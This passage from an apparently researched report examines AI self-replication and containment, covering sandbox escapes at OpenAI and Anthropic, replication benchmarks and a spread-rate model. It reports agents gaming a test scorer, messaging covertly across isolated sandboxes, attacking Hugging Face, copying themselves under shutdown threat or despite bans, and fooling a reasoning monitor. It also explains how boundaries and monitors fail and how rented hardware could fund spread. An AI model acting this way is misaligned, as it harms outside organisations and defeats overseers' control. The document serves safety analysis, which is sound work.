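The company would instead have to control which machines may contact which services. The computer that runs the saws doesn't need to call a language model, so a filter can block those calls. An office where staff use a commercial model all day has to allow them, and a replica on one of its laptops could use the same route.

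In theory, a model could also train a successor on the new machine instead of moving its weights. Hintze tested this with tiny models. A 1,791-byte program trained a model that could write the program out again, and its offspring reproduced in turn, but those models could do nothing else. When Hintze had a small pre-trained language model train its successor, this took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and transferred only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that reproducing large models this way is not yet practical.

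### Renting machines instead of breaking in

An agent also avoids the hardware shortage if it can rent what it needs. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a scenario of this kind called "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarise it as agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

Air and colleagues put the rental price of the processor for their 27-billion-parameter model at $1–2 an hour, and of the pair of H100s for the larger model at $5–8. At those rates, the 40 H100s that match two million hijacked TV boxes would cost $100–160 an hour. An agent with money would have little reason to hijack the boxes. They would be more useful to an agent that had no money or that cloud providers had already cut off.

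Rent also sets a threshold, since replicas that rent their hardware can multiply only if they earn more than the rent. Suppose a replica costs $36 a day to run and spends everything it earns on rent for itself and new copies. The population shrinks if each replica earns $30 a day, but it can double every day if each earns $72, until the replicas run short of work, people to defraud or providers willing to serve them. How much an agent could earn on its own is uncertain, which is the scenario's weakest point.

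Network boundaries matter mainly at the start of this scenario. An agent running inside a company needs an outbound connection before it can rent anything, and a filter that allows only approved destinations could block it. To copy private weights out, an agent that runs on them also has to get a very large file past any cap on outbound data.

Once the agent controls one rented machine, segmentation elsewhere no longer limits how many copies it can make. Segmentation inside a company's network would still protect the company if the replicas attacked it.

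The provider could reduce it by switching the machines off, which nobody can do to a scattered collection of TV boxes. But the provider would first have to recognise the agent among all the customers who rent the same processors to run the same public models. An agent might also look for a host that doesn't vet its customers. *personality self replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that promised to run agents on systems outside any person's direct control. The essay dismisses it as a likely cryptocurrency scam, but says it is plausible that a working version will appear within a year.

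## Have the boundaries around AI systems held?

AI companies also use network boundaries to contain their own models. Before releasing a model, they test how well it can hack, often with its safeguards off so that the results show its full ability. These tests run in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations from sandboxes the companies had believed were closed.

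The two companies' incidents are the best evidence so far on how well boundaries contain a program that can look for its own way out. Neither was a case of an AI spreading copies of itself across the internet. The companies had started the agents themselves, and their accounts don't describe an agent installing a working copy of itself on anyone else's machine.

### OpenAI's sandboxes, May to July 2026

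Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and most agents were supposed to work without contact with each other. However, agents often need ready-made software, so OpenAI let them download it from a package server inside the company. According to a technical report by OpenAI, many sandboxes logged in to this server with the same credential. The server could also fetch packages from the internet, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. It therefore connected the sandboxes indirectly to each other and to the internet.

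On 12 May, an agent in training left a message for other agents on the package server. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through that server, and several signs of trouble followed.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or see their significance |
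| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
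| 19 July | An alert pointed to agents attacking OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The rebuilt server held for about two days. Agents found another way to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and from there they attacked Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks,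 and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Like NotPetya at Maersk, they collected credentials, which let them into systems that Hugging Face's network protections would otherwise have blocked.

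The alert that led OpenAI to act came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server and eight days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about the company's response. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand complete transcripts of what agents wrote and did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They focused on 7–13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from the company, which had little reason to make them up.

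Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings during one training run. The technical report adds that some of the agents in the July attack had been trained while the package server was giving them unintended internet access. A model can learn from a leak in its training environment to look for more leaks. This has no parallel among worms, because a worm that gets through a hole does not make the next worm any better at finding holes unless a person learns from it.

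### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three Claude models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines.

Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside testing partner. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a harmful package on the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed by 15 systems. The package used the same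 kind of allowed path as Shai-Hulud, but nothing suggests that the package could copy itself. The third model compromised a company's application, then realised that the target was unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic found the earliest, from April, about three months later, and the two organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything either.

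Anthropic's first search did not find every case. It covered 141,006 test runs, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). These were the transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, but the search missed another set that also had access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

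Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

AI companies can go back through what their models did, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. Investigators have a much worse record for firewalls, whose successes leave little trace. But the AI companies' records are only useful if somebody searches them, and the first search depended on Anthropic's mistaken beliefs about which tests were connected. A company that maps its network by checking only the connections it knows about has the same problem.

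Anthropic also changed its view of Claude's part in the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, since Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. In a re-creation of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%, but Anthropic is unsure how well the re-creation predicts real behaviour. Anthropic still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. METR has begun an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff.

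When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it paused hacking tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing infrastructure, Axios reported. It has since introduced more thorough monitoring and hardened the environments where it trains and tests models. Outside partners must also meet new requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

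### A breached boundary and a missing one

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary, while Anthropic's tests had no working boundary. The two failures resemble different worm outbreaks.

Anthropic's case most resembles the one at Davis-Besse, where the plant's staff did not know that a consultant's line bypassed their firewall. In both cases, people relied on a barrier because they were wrong about how the network was connected. Such mistakes are fairly easy to find. Trying to open a public website from inside each test machine before the run would have revealed the connection immediately.

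OpenAI's sandboxes could have passed that test because they blocked direct connections. The agents instead used an allowed path, as NotPetya did when it arrived in a software update. OpenAI repeated another mistake from Davis-Besse when a warning reached one group of employees but not the people who later needed it.

However, OpenAI's boundary failed through flaws in the equipment enforcing it, which did not happen in any of the worm outbreaks described earlier. The package server was part of that boundary, and the agents found flaws in it that its maker had not known about. When OpenAI closed the paths it had discovered, agents found others within days. The worm record therefore probably makes boundaries look stronger than they are against capable agents. Operators can no longer assume that a filter will hold because its rules are right and all traffic passes through it.

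The incidents are weaker evidence about how often this happens. The OpenAI experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message exchange. But the agents were not independent trials, because once a few found a way through, they told the rest. One success among thousands of attempts was enough, just as one infected machine was enough in the simulations of Code Red.

### What OpenAI changed

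OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also isolated sandboxes more strictly and, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, began monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. The monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

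These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to both TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast reports that the model ran for another two and a half hours.

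OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the one in July. But Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it directly tested the new defences, which proved insufficient. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but the boundary had failed again.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any such training run.

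On 23 October OpenAI went further and ended internet access while training its most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links this step to the series of incidents. OpenAI had also set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. It is far better for a company's own testers to find such holes first, but the result suggests that even a careful redesign leaves some.

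In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's current safeguards. Training is offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a central system can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company no longer relies on sandboxes alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxes alone were inadequate for highly capable models.

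### Containment in the Toronto study

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes how the Toronto researchers set out to contain a program they had built to spread. They assumed the agent might take over everything on the machine where it ran, so they put every control outside the virtual machines, in the host system and its supporting services. The agent did rewrite its own code several times after an attack or a replication attempt failed.

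There were four layers:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it, an approach called default deny.
- A package store answered the agent's requests for software, but contained only copies that the researchers had saved beforehand.
- The physical servers were cut off as well, so that the package store and other supporting services could not become a way out.
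- A separate check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the agent outside the test environment.

Another program continually checked that the rules were still in place, and a further one restored them if something had changed.

The package store is the clearest difference from OpenAI's original sandboxes. Agents in both places could install software, but OpenAI's server fetched it from the internet on request, while the Toronto store had no outside source to fetch from. An agent that took over the Toronto store would still have had to get past the block on the servers themselves. Anthropic's error would also have been less likely under this design. With default deny, a forgotten connection stays closed if it runs through the filter, and the continual checks should reveal a missing filter.

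The Toronto design had a much easier test, however. Its agent used a small model and had plenty of vulnerable machines to attack inside the test network, so it had little reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's agents were far more capable and often had nothing to do except search for a way around an impossible task. The Toronto design is sound, but the study can't show that it would contain a leading model.

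### Which measures answer the failures worms exposed

Removing live internet access is the strongest of these measures, because many of the worst worm infections spread through permitted connections. Most organisations could not do this, because they need their outside connections, as a hospital or a shipping company does. An AI company can often give a model saved copies of what it needs instead, but an offline training environment still has the weaknesses of an air gap.

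The companies' responses also deal with shared credentials, which mattered so much at Maersk. OpenAI removed the login its sandboxes shared and began reducing permanent access rights. Agents that break into one sandbox should now find less there that gives them access to the others.

Because some connections go unrecorded, network boundaries need regular testing. OpenAI uses its own models to attack its boundaries, which is better than relying on inventories like those companies drew up after worm outbreaks, since an inventory can include only the connections somebody already knows about. However, a model under test may be more capable than the models that checked the boundary, in which case OpenAI would learn about the remaining holes only when the new model found them.

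Reaction time is harder to judge. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic system gives the order. A fast halt would have achieved little in May and June, when staff saw signs of trouble but did not recognise what they meant. It would have helped in September, when the alert came quickly but the shutdown failed. Under OpenAI's August rules, about an hour could pass between detection and a halt. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face. But each replication in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could copy itself once or twice in that hour, which is around the epidemic threshold.

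Detection could also fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A model's written claims can't mislead a detector in this way if it only watches network traffic from outside, like the devices proposed in 2004.

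A halt also works only on computers that the company controls. In July the agents' models were still running at OpenAI, so stopping the models would have stopped the agents, regardless of what programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers. If an agent had installed a copy of itself, including its model, on a computer outside OpenAI's control, OpenAI could not have switched that copy off.

There is no sign that this has happened. In an interview discussed by 北京商报, the American politician Andrew Yang repeated an unnamed laboratory head's opinion that the July agents had left self-copying instructions around the web. OpenAI has not confirmed this claim. The company has published research on instructions that spread between AI agents like a worm, but it observed them only in simulated training and tests.

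## What replication evaluations test and what they leave out

The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened accidentally while the companies were testing other skills, but researchers also test replication deliberately. A replication evaluation measures whether an AI agent can carry out some or all of the steps of copying itself to another machine. Most public knowledge of how well agents replicate comes from these evaluations, but hardly any include a working boundary that the agent has to cross.

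### Separate steps and complete copies

*RepliBench*, AISI's benchmark, tests the steps of replication one at a time. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them.

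Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models could start machines at cloud providers, write self-spreading programs, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and other companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

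These scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts scores about 52%. This is a sensible way to measure whether a program that can keep trying is able to do a task at all, but it gives little idea of how fast the program would spread.

The 2025 results are now mostly out of date. In December of that year, AISI reported that several replication-related abilities were improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, success on simplified replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, but AISI still thought replication in the real world unlikely. The trend continued on Palisade's whole task, which includes breaking in, where Air and colleagues measured success rates of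 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Opus 4.6.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai earlier tested the whole process except the break-in. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they built agents from 32 models and gave each ten attempts to set up a complete, running copy of itself. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded seven times out of ten, and a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a mid-range PC, succeeded three times.

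OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently found that stronger models could do only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out what the models could do, and they published their own harness so that others could check. But the tasks also differed. The Fudan agents got into the target with a passkey the researchers had supplied, while OpenAI's test at the same stage involved a Bitcoin wallet. An agent that can install itself on a machine it already has access to may still be unable to obtain such a machine.

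*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, an essay on the Fudan group's first replication study, accepts that the agents copied themselves onto another filesystem. It argues that researchers should now ask which of several possible red lines a system has crossed.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication from 0 to 5. Copying a file within one folder is level 0, starting a new process on the same machine is level 1, and copying to a neighbouring container (a lightweight virtual computer) is level 2. Level 3 means reaching a remote machine, and level 4 means spreading across a network. A second scale grades persistence, from a copy that ends when its parent does to one that survives in the hardware.

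Eight models passed 26 of 40 tests on this benchmark. But its five tasks stop at level 2 on both scales, and a firewall or an internal filter normally starts to matter at level 3. The agents also copied only code, not model weights. By default, each experiment allowed about 10 megabytes of network traffic, while the largest set of weights in Palisade's experiment was more than 10,000 times that size.

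### Copying that nobody asked for

In the main Fudan test, the instruction began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance". The figure of 11 models that replicated comes from this direct request, although Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes them as having replicated when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Pan and colleagues also ran separate scenarios in which an agent noticed, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down. They report cases in which the agent then copied itself without an explicit instruction.

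*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, focuses on this question. It put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster, a group of computers whose management software can start and stop copies of a program. In one scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions did not mention replication.

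Starting another copy is often the right response to a heavy load, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent started more copies than the task needed, which they call the overuse rate. An agent's restraint in one situation was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In the first scenario, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials, but only Qwen made too many, and it did so every time. Under the threat of shutdown, Claude made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, and Qwen in none.

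Some of the differences are too small to rely on. When the instructions forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten. When they also warned that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. The difference is only one trial, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that survival pressure can bring the risk back. Overuse rose from none to two, which is also weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial despite the ban, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed it completely.

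The copying in the second scenario may also not have been misbehaviour. The agent's job was to keep the service running while something removed it, and a human engineer might well have started more copies too. The scenario is better evidence that agents will use replication as an ordinary tool than that they want to survive.

The agents already had permission to start copies and did so over an allowed path inside the cluster, so a filter between machines would not have blocked them. A limit on the number of copies the cluster will start would be the relevant barrier, but the evaluation did not test one.

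### What stood between the machines

The newest Fudan study, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers the step that the earlier one left out by testing whether 19 models could break into 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw and either one or three programs without any, and the agent received only the server's address. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got into 69.3% of the servers running two programs, and the weakest got into 10.7% of those running four. The study did not test replication, because nothing was copied.

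The table compares these evaluations with the three replication experiments of 2026 described earlier.

| Evaluation | Was copying requested? | Was a real boundary in the way? | Was every target vulnerable? | Were defenders active? | Did weights move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, RepliBench | Yes, in separate steps | Only simple or simulated protections | Does not apply | None described | In some tasks |
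| Pan and colleagues | Yes, in the main test | No | Researchers supplied access | No | Yes, the agent's own |
| Luo and colleagues | No copying involved | No | Yes, one known flaw each | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Researchers supplied access | In one scenario, a process that removed copies | The agent did not have to move them |
| Raizada and colleagues, SOCK | Yes | No | Does not apply | No, a monitor only kept records | No, only code |
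| Air and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only in a separate test |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes | No | Yes, no password needed | None described | Yes, a smaller model's |

The third column shows the main reason these results are hard to compare with the history of worms. In the 2025 Fudan test, the original and the copy were two containers on one physical server. Luo and colleagues placed the attacker and the target together on one small isolated network. In both cases the isolation protected outside systems from the experiment, but nothing separated the agent from its target.

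An evaluation of this kind measures spread after the boundaries have failed. The closest parallel in the history of worms is NotPetya's spread through Maersk once it was inside and held an administrator's credential. These tests include nothing like the firewalls, the consultant's line at Davis-Besse or the USB sticks at Natanz. AISI's cyber ranges come closer, but the agents there did not have to copy themselves. No test in the table combines a real boundary, a defender and a complete copy.

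Luo and colleagues call their study a first step. They note that a large real-world attack would also require moving to other machines and gaining higher privileges, often while getting past decoy servers and active defences.

### Why a low or a high score can mislead

A low score can come from one missing step. The models AISI tested in 2025 struggled with identity checks, which would stop an agent from opening an account by itself. But a person who wanted to release the agent could open the account in advance, and the agent's low score on that task would then be a poor measure of the danger.

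Luo and colleagues found that the strongest models failed mainly because of limited tools and clumsy tool use, rather than poor reasoning. But tools can also supply a step that the model is missing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke into a server through a flaw made public in April 2025, after its training data ended, because the public toolkit it was using already contained an exploit. Updating a toolkit can therefore make an agent more dangerous without any change to the model.

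Time limits have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues gave each attempt up to about 40 minutes, or 40 steps. Pan and colleagues allowed 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones, and compared the limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping. Companies take much longer than that to notice intruders. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days, which is 360 times as long as a 40-minute run. GPT-6.2 Astra always solved Zero Energy but typically needed more than 15 hours, so it could have failed most attempts under a two-hour limit.

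High scores mislead for a different reason. In Anthropic's test on simulated devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in every run but one, and seven in that one, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*. That is 39 successes out of a possible 40. But the tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The result shows that the agent can install and relaunch a model when nothing stops it. It is very weak evidence of how the agent would do on a company network where each device sits behind a filter and requires a login.

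The secure programs in the 2026 Fudan study make its servers somewhat more realistic. The 19 models broke into 39% of servers on average when each server had one secure program, and 36% when each had three. The agents were evidently good at finding the one weak program among several, but every server had one. On a server with none of the known flaws, the agents would have had to discover a new one, and the study did not measure how often they could do that.

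If an agent fails every version of a step despite having good tools and plenty of time, that is fairly good evidence that it can't yet spread unaided. Once an agent succeeds at a step, defenders have good reason to stop relying on the difficulty of that step for protection.

### What a result would have to report

Outbreak investigators usually had to work out afterwards what conditions a worm had faced. Researchers who run an evaluation know the conditions from the start and could publish them with the score. Five pieces of information would make the results much easier to compare with the historical record on worms.

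A report on a replication evaluation should say which network boundaries the agent faced and what traffic they were meant to allow. "The agent crossed a firewall" could mean that it attacked a public web server, as Code Red did, or that it broke the firewall itself, which is much more alarming. The list of allowed paths should include the evaluation's own supporting services, because these can also be part of the network, as OpenAI's package server turned out to be.

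The third is the share of reachable machines that were vulnerable. The fourth is the share of the agent's attempts to cross a boundary that succeeded. The last is how long a crossing took compared with how long detection took, or would probably have taken.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these figures. Suppose a replica works undetected for a time *D*, and each attempt on a machine takes a time *t*. If a share *v* of the machines it can reach are vulnerable, and it succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts on those, the average number of new replicas it makes is

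R = (D / t) × v × s

The formula assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that the replica doesn't run out of targets. The next table is for an agent that needs one hour per attempt and succeeds against a third of vulnerable machines.

| Share of reachable machines that are vulnerable | New replicas if detected after 10 hours | New replicas if detected after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
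| All | 3.3 | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

An evaluation with only vulnerable targets would give the agent the same score, 33%, in all six rows, yet the outbreak dies out in three of them and grows in the other three. A reader needs to know the share of vulnerable machines and the time to detection to tell which case applies.

Published scores often don't give the success rate for a single attempt. Luo and colleagues tried each server three times and counted it as broken into if any attempt worked. The best model broke into 69.3% of servers by this count. Its success rate per attempt could be as low as 23%, if exactly one try in three succeeded on each of those servers, or as high as 69%, if all three did. In the middle row of the table, with detection after ten days, the low rate gives about 6 new replicas and the high rate about 17.

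SOCK's overall score hides even more, because it combines success with speed, stealth and use of computing resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. Someone deciding how to protect a network would want to see each measure separately.

Reports should also give the number of attempts when the agent never gets through. An agent that can cross a boundary in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 failed attempts. Even a 1% rate would be dangerous if many replicas can test the boundary, since 1,000 attempts would produce ten crossings on average. Reports should also specify whether the agents could share what they learned, as those at OpenAI did.

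Evaluations could provide better data than the worm record. Firewalls' successes against worms mostly went unrecorded, but in a test network researchers can log every attempt to cross a boundary, including failed ones. They can also measure how long a crossing took instead of inferring it from when the damage began. They usually can't measure a realistic detection time, because a laboratory has no ordinary staff with other work to do. A report could still give each crossing time so that readers can compare it with a detection time from their own organisation.

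Persistence is harder to compare. SOCK tests whether a copy keeps running after its parent has stopped and whether it restarts on a schedule. Conficker lasted for years mainly because people left infected machines alone, and Slammer disappeared from a server as soon as somebody shut the machine down. How long a replica survives depends on the machines' owners at least as much as on the program, so a persistence score from an unattended test network is best read as a measure of technique.

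### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Pan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed replication at the highest level of risk in their threat models. OpenAI's framework at the time listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks.

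OpenAI gave replication a less prominent place in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. Research categories cover abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and better evaluations for them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for loss of control, where a model that spread by itself would most naturally belong.

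Anthropic may have moved in the same direction. The website Live in the Future claims that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards about three months before Palisade published its results. This claim is a critic's reading of the policy and does not come from Anthropic.

The case for leaving replication as a subject for research is weaker after the experiments of 2026 than it was in April 2025, when models failed at several of the steps. There are still reasonable arguments for giving replication less weight. Copying files and starting programs are ordinary skills for an agent that helps run computer systems, so a threshold based on them alone would soon apply to every useful model. The harm also depends more on whether an agent can break into other systems or would try to.

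Companies also have to use the evidence differently as models improve. AISI designed RepliBench so that failure would be informative. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, and a developer can cite that in arguing that the model is safe. AISI does not claim that a model which passes every task can replicate in practice. But once a model passes, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to replicate, and has to show instead that the developer's boundaries and monitoring would hold, which none of the scores in this section can show. OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 both followed real escapes, and neither depended on a replication score.

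A threshold worded to cover only models that copy themselves could miss the most successful agent in Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, because it installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself.
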